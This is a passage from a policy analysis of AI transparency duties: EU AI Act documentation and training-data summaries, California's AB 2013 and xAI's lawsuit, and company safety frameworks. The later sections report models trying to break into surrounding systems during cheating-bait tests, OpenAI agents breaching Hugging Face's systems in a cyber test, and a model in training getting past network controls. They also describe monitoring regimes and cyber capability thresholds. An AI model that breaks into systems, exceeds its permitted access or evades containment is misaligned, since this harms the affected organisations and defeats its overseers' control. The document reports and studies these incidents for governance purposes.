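Maienza explains in *Trade Secrets in the AI Era* why developers worry about these files. An AI company's advantage often lies in how it trains its systems rather than in the source code, and companies increasingly protect this knowledge as trade secrets, sometimes instead of patenting it. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its value once competitors know it. Much of what a competitor would like to know is in the fields reserved for the authorities, which cover training methods, design choices and data selection.

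Google made this complaint even as it agreed to sign the Code in July 2025. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company, warned that "requirements that expose trade secrets could chill European model development", as Euronews (2025) reported.

The Act protects confidential information mainly through Article 78, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces. Authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it against cyberattacks, and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. This reduces the damage a leak could do, because the AI Office shouldn't keep developers' files indefinitely. But deleting data may also make it harder for officials to compare models over several years.

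Confidentiality has limits. Article 78 refers to the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, including those that protect journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities can still issue warnings, and the Commission may share confidential information, which could include a developer's file, with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that Article 78 protects companies too well. It argues that regulators must show they strictly need the information, a standard the Act doesn't define, while a company can often obstruct access merely by claiming confidentiality. The criticism of the undefined standard is fair, but the point about obstruction applies better to downstream providers' access than to the AI Office's. Article 53(1) includes the trade-secret reservation in point (b), which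 covers downstream providers, but not in point (a), which covers the authorities. Article 78 mostly restricts what officials may request and how they treat it, and doesn't give companies a general right to withhold secrets from them. A company could still dispute whether a particular item is strictly necessary, and the delay might help it almost as much as a refusal. The Commission's enforcement powers, including formal requests for information, began only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether this happens.

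The public has no right to see the completed form. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of it, although the separate training-content summary overlaps with some of the data fields. Secrecy is hard to justify for the items that a developer must give to companies intending to build on its model, since those companies could include competitors. The case for secrecy is stronger for detailed training methods. Compute and energy fall in between. Publishing rounded figures, like those for national authorities, would help researchers compare models without revealing much about how a developer trained them.

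### What changed from the drafts

The final Code requires less detail than its drafts did. The second draft, of December 2024, would have required developers to tell downstream providers the exact number of parameters in a model and how many are active when it answers. The authorities could have asked for the names of the developer's web crawlers, the share of data from each source, and the number and location of the people hired to create or label data. They could also have asked for the location of the training hardware and the emissions from training. The form in the final Code has no fields for any of this.

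The form first appeared in March 2025, in Oliver and Bommasani's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under that draft, a developer that built on another general-purpose model had to attach or link to that model's documentation, or state that it wasn't accessible. The final form requires only the name and version of the earlier model. The third draft also had one figure for training compute, to two significant digits, and the final version added the rounded figure for national authorities.

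The drafters also shortened the period for keeping old documentation. It now ends 10 years after the model's launch, rather than 10 years after its withdrawal from the market as in the third draft. A developer that launched a model in March 2026 and withdrew it in March 2031 would have to keep the documentation until 2036 instead of 2041.

The final Code gives developers 14 days to answer downstream providers' requests for information, whereas the third draft required answers only "in a timely manner". But the final text limits the information providers can get about a model's capabilities and limitations to what is relevant to integrating the model into their own system, and it expressly protects the developer's trade secrets when they ask for more.

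## Public summaries of training data and copyright policies

A novelist who suspects that an AI company trained a model on her books can't see the company's confidential files, so she depends on two other duties in Article 53 of the AI Act. Point (c) requires the company to have a copyright policy, which includes respecting copyright owners' opt-outs, and point (d) requires it to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

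### How the opt-out works

Copying a copyrighted work in the EU normally requires the owner's permission. The 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. AI developers rely on this exception to train on works they haven't licensed, but it doesn't apply if the owner has expressly reserved the rights. On the web, owners often do this with robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator tells crawlers (programs that collect web pages) which pages not to visit.

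The Code of Practice's copyright chapter has five measures for signatories to follow, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Measure 1.1 requires each signatory to keep a single, up-to-date copyright policy for all its general-purpose models and to assign clear responsibilities for it within the company. The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary of the policy but doesn't require it, so rightsholders such as novelists may never see the policy.

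Measures 1.2 and 1.3 govern crawling. A signatory may collect only lawfully accessible content. Its crawlers may not bypass paywalls and must skip websites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers. They must also obey robots.txt and other widely recognised machine-readable signals. The signatory explains publicly how its crawlers treat such signals and offers rightsholders automatic notifications. If the signatory also runs a search engine, a website that opts out of training should not lose its place in the search results.

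Measure 1.4 requires signatories to have technical safeguards that make the finished model less likely to reproduce protected works, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. The safeguards must also work in other companies' products. Measure 1.5 requires signatories to consider rightsholders' complaints fairly and promptly, unless the complaints are plainly groundless or repetitive.

Following all five measures doesn't guarantee compliance with copyright law, which remains a matter for the courts. The opt-out is also limited because robots.txt applies to a website, not to every copy of a work. A novelist can edit the file on her own site, but not on a bookseller's site or one that hosts a pirated copy. Measures 1.2 and 1.3 concern crawling, so they don't clearly cover a dataset that someone else crawled and published online.

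### What goes into the summary

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. Providers must use the template whether or not they have signed the Code. They report on all stages of training, including fine-tuning. They can leave out documents that a model only retrieves while answering a question, unless it is also trained on them.

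The first of the template's three sections covers general information. The provider identifies itself, the versions of the model and any earlier model it modified, and gives the date the model reached the EU market. It also describes the types of content and the languages in the data, and gives the date of the latest material. For each of text, images, audio and video, it ticks one of three size ranges. These can be wide, and the middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold difference. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, the public would learn only that the figure was above 10 trillion.

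The second section lists the sources of the data, in varying detail.

| Source | What the developer discloses | What the novelist can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of and links to the "large" ones; a general description of the rest | She can search a named dataset for her books |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of content (text, images and so on) | Nothing about which publishers are involved |
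| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are already publicly known; otherwise a general description | Probably nothing about individual books |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; dates; kinds of sites; a list of the top domains | Whether a site was a major source, but not which pages the developer took |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with the model or data from its other products, and which products | Nothing about individual books |
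| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that generated it, if they are on the market; information about any others | She can look up the other model's summary |
| Anything else, such as books the developer scanned | A description in prose | Possibly that it scanned books |

The Commission requires so little about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and know about them already. (An author whose publisher signed the contract may not.)

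A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of the same type that the developer used. If 10 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens came from public datasets, the developer would have to name every dataset that contributed more than 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 novels, at about 130,000 tokens each, contains only 26 billion. The developer could therefore describe it in general terms without naming it, which is probably the template's most important gap for the novelist.

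For scraped websites, the developer lists the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A novelist's website with a few sample chapters would be unlikely to appear on either list.

The Commission didn't make clear how to calculate the 10 per cent. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, asked whether it applies to each type of content separately or to everything together. Video takes up far more storage than text, so in a single ranking by file size, video sites could push newspapers and publishers off the list. The Commission wants the list to be "representative" across types of content, which counts against a single ranking, but it gives no method.

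In the third section, the developer says whether it has signed the Code and how it respects opt-outs, including those honoured by third parties that supplied its datasets. The summary therefore covers some data that the Code's crawling measures do not. The developer also describes in general terms how it removes illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material.

The provider must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market, on its own website and wherever else it publicly distributes the model. If it trains the model on further data that require changes to the summary, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

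The AI Office can check whether a provider has correctly filled in the template for the training data summary, but it will not investigate whether a particular book was in the data.

### What developers have published

The largest developers were slow to publish full summaries. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* says both companies described their training data only very briefly, with much less detail than the template requires, and it makes the same criticism of Mistral.

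*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search for summaries using search engines, model repositories, technical reports and companies' legal pages. The search found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document that resembled the template but didn't claim to be the required summary.

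The researchers then scored the five documents on 242 criteria, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. They gave each criterion a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted it by importance. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness made up the transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension made up the usefulness score. One researcher did the scoring and another verified it.

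| Model (developer) | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft left out whole sections and answered one question about its use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". SpeakLeash lost points for referring readers to outside papers for details of its public datasets.

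The scores measure how well a company filled in the form, which is easier for a company with little to report. The template requires almost nothing about licensed data, and Bria, which trained its model only on such data, got full marks in every section on data sources. A company that filled in the form carefully but left out an embarrassing dataset might also score well. The low marks for Phi-4 are still informative, because anyone can see that an answer is missing.

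More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, gives the August 2026 count in the title of *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Mondaq reports that later that month the AI Office formally questioned more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary. The lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now covers 80 summaries, many of which the lab still finds vague or incomplete. Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, has also filed a summary for its Muse Spark model, according to the blogger Maynard.

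The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. Both dates fall in the last week before enforcement began. OpenAI describes both models as new, not as modifications of earlier ones, so neither summary can rely on an older model's summary for part of the data.

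OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies its disclosures to the model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows one summary to cover several versions only if its content would be identical for each and the provider specifies which versions it covers. OpenAI can't yet know whether the content would be identical for future releases. If it trains a later version on substantially different data, it will have to update the summary despite this wording.

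As of August, the AI Accountability Lab had found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI published a summary for its Grok model, but the summary's section on illegal content didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material or describe any other relevant measure.

The lab also noticed that none of the summaries mention the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. The omission looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove that any developer broke the rules. A disputed collection of books could fall below the 3 per cent threshold, or a developer could have used it only for an older model that has until 2027 to comply. Some of the allegations may also be wrong. Readers can't tell from the summaries which explanation is correct.

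### Should developers list individual works?

Rightsholders who want a list of works argue that an opt-out is of little use if they can't find out when a developer has ignored it. To enforce their rights, they have to show that the developer copied their work, but only the developer knows what it copied. Its summary lists datasets and domains at best, so they say they need a list of works.

The developer is not always the only one who can tell whether a novel was used for training. If a summary names a public dataset, the novelist can download and search it. If the model recites pages of her novel, that is also some evidence. A court can order a company to provide information under the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, but she would have to go to court first, with whatever evidence she already had. If the book is in an unnamed dataset and the model never recites it,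 it seems that only the developer would know.

Developers reply that the choice of training data is a trade secret. xAI, which is suing California over a similar law, calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). With a complete list of works, a competitor could copy the selection without repeating the experiments behind it. This argument is plausible for a carefully chosen collection but much less so for web pages that every developer has scraped. xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap, according to PPC Land (2026).

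They also object that a list would be impractical. At 1,000 tokens per web page, 15 trillion tokens would fill 15 billion pages, many with no record of who owns the text. A computer could still search a list too long for anyone to read. A crawler needs the address of every page it fetches, so a developer that kept those addresses could let owners look up their own pages. Pirated copies would be harder to find, because they may have the wrong title or none.

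A search tool would also expose less than a published list, as long as the developer checked who was asking. Without this check, a competitor could reconstruct the list by sending millions of queries. So the objections to publishing everything don't rule out a more limited right to ask about one's own work.

The European Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a domain missing from the summary. But this is voluntary, and rightsholders have to ask about a specific domain, which doesn't help a novelist who doesn't know where the developer found her book.

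The Commission does not require a list of works, mainly because the Act calls for a "summary", which according to the Act's preamble should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". This is a fair reading of the law, but it doesn't address the rightsholders' complaint that they need more than a summary to enforce their rights.

### California's law and the xAI case

AB 2013, a California law separate from SB 53, has required summaries of training data since 1 January 2026. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law covers generative AI systems available to Californians, including free ones, and has no size threshold or general exemption for open models.

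| | EU training-content summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The Commission's template | 12 topics, no template |
| Older releases | Models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Applies now to releases since January 2022 |
| Sources | Large public datasets by name; top scraped domains | Sources or owners of datasets |
| Amount of data | Three broad ranges for each type | Number of data points; ranges or estimates allowed for datasets that keep changing |
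| Copyright | Measures to respect opt-outs | Whether datasets contain protected material; whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Purpose of the data | Not required | How the datasets serve the system's purpose |

California's list of topics is longer in some respects, but the law requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't define how detailed it must be. OpenAI published a single disclosure covering its systems. It lists broad sources such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. The novelist could learn more from a properly completed EU template, which might at least give her a dataset to search.

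xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 and published a limited disclosure of its own the next day. (The company now goes by SpaceXAI.) It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids, and that it compels speech in violation of the First. It also calls the law too vague to follow.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published general disclosures without suing. If the state accepts those as sufficient, xAI will have to explain why its own compliance would reveal more in order to support its trade-secret claim. xAI's best argument may be that the law also covers models from before it was passed, when a developer could reasonably expect to keep the information secret.

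On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had mostly described the industry in general terms. According to PPC Land, xAI hadn't claimed that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. He also found the vagueness claim premature, noting that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its complaint.

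The speech claim depended on how strictly the court should examine the law. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, under which the state needs a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between competing products. He therefore applied a less strict test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He wasn't convinced that the summaries would be useless to consumers, but there was still little evidence on whether the law went too far. In his view, xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which wasn't enough to suspend the law.

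xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. At the hearing on 18 November 2026 the judges seemed sceptical of its case, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports, though one of them asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so AB 2013 remains in force. Even a ruling for xAI at this stage would only suspend the law against the company while the case continues.

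The reasoning could still affect other laws that require AI companies to disclose information, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A Ninth Circuit ruling on California's climate laws, issued nine days before the hearing, gives some indication of the court's approach. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked duties to report emissions elsewhere in the supply chain and to assess climate-related financial risks. A training data summary looks more like the disclosures the court allowed, since it mostly consists of facts about what the company itself did. A safety framework may be harder to defend on that reasoning, because it requires a developer to assess how dangerous its models might become.

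## Company safety frameworks and system cards as voluntary promises

Even where a law requires a safety framework, the developer chooses most of the standards in it and can therefore change a standard it is about to miss.

### What a framework contains

A safety framework starts by listing the dangers it covers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and AI that improves itself, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research.

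Developers set one or more capability thresholds for each danger, which describe what a model must be able to do before the developer treats it as more dangerous. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

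A test score alone can't show whether a model has reached a threshold like that. A model may answer every exam question about viruses and still be little help in a laboratory. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified some of its tests in advance. The company dropped this approach in 2024 because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early. Its staff instead had to argue that a model was still far enough below the threshold.

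The framework then lists the safeguards a dangerous model needs. At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the safeguards are good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The board and the trust need to approve the decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

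### One threshold from end to end: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's two upper levels for cybersecurity are High and Critical. OpenAI considers a model High if it can give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions, or if it can write working remote attacks on well-defended systems using "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Critical differs from High mostly in how many systems the model can attack and how little help it needs.

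On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. That possibility was enough to trigger new precautions, including a requirement, starting the same day, to monitor Astra whenever anyone ran it with access to tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

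Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-day flaws in doing so. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It took over the computer through a file opened in the browser, and on the operating system it gave an ordinary user account full control.

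On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, while the expert tests OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI reached its conclusion from the evidence "all together", without a published rule for how much evidence is enough. This was the cautious choice, since the label brought delays and stricter safeguards. But the same discretion would let a company explain away a result it didn't like.

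At this level, the safeguards must stop criminals from misusing the model and stop the model from attacking anything without permission. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past Astra's refusals, so filters or account monitoring would have had to catch it. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

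To test for unauthorised attacks, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. A model that recognised the trap would also make no attempts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested as a limitation of its risk assessment.

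OpenAI decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the framework's standard for release. The framework doesn't attach a number to "sufficiently", and on 1 September OpenAI left further details of the tests for the system card at launch. So the company defined the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, and judged the safeguards before the public could read the full results.

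### System cards and Anthropic's risk reports

Companies usually publish a system card only when they release a model, so the card may come too late, or not at all, if the danger lies in how the company uses the model internally. A developer could use an unreleased model for its own research for months without publishing one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, which are meant to fill this gap. Under the version now in force, Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic decides between reports that it has such a model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

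A Risk Report must also do more than list test results. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The chapter on sabotage in the August 2026 report presents a chain of claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company would probably catch most harmful behaviour. This lets critics challenge a specific claim. In one section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment.

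Anthropic may redact the public version to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety and privacy, but it must disclose that it has made each redaction. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Anthropic must arrange an outside review of all or part of the report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Otherwise, it must do so only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge the company's conclusions for themselves. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research.

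Anthropic's automated-research threshold has already caused problems. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it crossed if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in one year, probably because AI is doing much of the research. If better methods and more computing power normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the rate of progress would make it 81 times as effective.

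METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, after seeing a private version of the report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, though METR could say when this affected its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" from METR's related study of Anthropic's research speed and that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would have shown other companies how to go faster.

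Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that the model probably had not met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress.

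They still leave it unclear whether Anthropic now has to arrange an outside review even if the trust doesn't ask for one. If only future models will cross the threshold, Anthropic can argue that it has no "highly capable" model yet, so it may heavily redact its next Risk Report without an outside review. Anthropic apparently wanted the threshold and the definition of "highly capable" to match, which suggests the opposite answer. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides such questions of interpretation.

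### What five companies promise to publish

Other companies' promises are looser. The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe 2025 frameworks that the companies may have since replaced. The entry for OpenAI describes its April 2025 framework.

| Company | What it promises to disclose | When | Right to redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Reports covering public models and some internal ones | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for much riskier models | For legal reasons, trade secrets, public safety and privacy; it must disclose each redaction |
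| OpenAI | The scope and results of its tests, the reasons for release, and safeguards for models above the High threshold | At major deployments | Where necessary, for example to protect safety or intellectual property |
| Google DeepMind | Information for governments about a model that poses a serious risk without adequate safeguards | When a model reaches such a level; an aim, not a firm promise | It may take confidentiality and security into account |
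| Meta | Information about how it develops and evaluates models, for instance in model cards and research papers | No fixed schedule | It chooses what to include |
| xAI | Possibly test results, reviews of its own compliance and figures on internal AI use | Test results at major releases; otherwise no fixed schedule | To protect public safety, national security and intellectual property |

Only Anthropic commits to reporting on a set schedule. The companies also promise to inform different audiences. Google DeepMind, for example, could keep its promise by telling a government about a dangerous model without telling the public. A company can publish more than its framework requires.

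### Where the promises came from

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, voluntarily committed at the White House to outside testing before release and public reports on each significant new model's abilities and limits. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies went further and agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Regulators could later build on these documents. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the Code's third draft with documents from over a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies, but they didn't check whether the companies did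 what the passages described.

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is not legally enforceable. Compared with the earlier commitments, the accord puts less weight on publishing documents and more on letting outsiders examine a company.

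OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study how AI models behave. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents these agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. The four organisations get access to unreleased models, training data and staff. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but finds it weaker than the employee-level access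 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### What a voluntary promise binds

A framework binds a company only until the company changes it. At Anthropic, the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it could announce a change and apply it on the same day.

Some promises are also easier to keep than they look. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep it in place or to report noteworthy departures from it later. Anthropic could therefore weaken a safeguard, say so in its next report and still keep its promise, although it should try hard not to raise the risk significantly for long. The separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company calls them "no hard commitments".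 One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic assessed its own work on this goal and declared it complete in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

Anthropic's policy creates some pressure from inside. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether its judgements were sound. A promise can also have legal effects without a special AI law. For example, a company that misleads investors about its safety policy risks breaking securities law.

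Anthropic keeps a separate document, its "frontier compliance framework," for its legal duties. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that this framework is weaker than the voluntary policy and contains no binding provisions on internal use. When the documents are separate, a law that holds a company to its official framework may not cover the more ambitious promises it makes elsewhere.

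### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait, whatever its competitors did.

Version 3.0 removed this in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the most demanding standards are in the recommendations. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those on its own. It argues that if one company stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

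Anthropic still pledges to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also pledges to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. The first condition will rarely be met. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

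Anthropic can still choose to pause. In November 2026 it postponed the initial training of its next major model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Under the old policy, outsiders could have asked whether the company was obliged to wait, but now they mostly have to rely on its judgement.

### What OpenAI changed after the summer of 2026

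In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI changed its practices first and left changes to its safety framework for later. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff are expected to stop an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

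In the same post, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to develop the framework further. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. This documentation is modelled on the "safety case" used in aviation and nuclear power, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI admits that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries.

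Training had become the weak point because a framework that mainly controls release does little about harm a model causes before release. Even with the new measures, a model in training got past the network controls on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November OpenAI said it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release.

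### Should companies be free to revise their frameworks?

Companies have found mistakes in their first frameworks. Anthropic originally promised a full round of tests every three months and found that the deadline led to rushed work. It has also had to redefine its automated-research threshold repeatedly. In July 2026 it added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged. If OpenAI had been unable to revise its rules after July, it would have had to keep safeguards designed for less capable models.

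Competition is another reason for flexibility. A company that waits alone bears all the losses from the delay, but much of the danger remains as long as its rivals continue. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI now proposes common standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind, but it doesn't specify who would enforce them.

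The case against these voluntary promises rests largely on timing. When Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the automated-research threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework took effect without the pledge to pause.

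The critic thezvi says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to stop if necessary can't easily undo that choice. Regulators who might otherwise have passed a stricter law also can't rely much on a promise that a company abandons once it becomes hard to keep.

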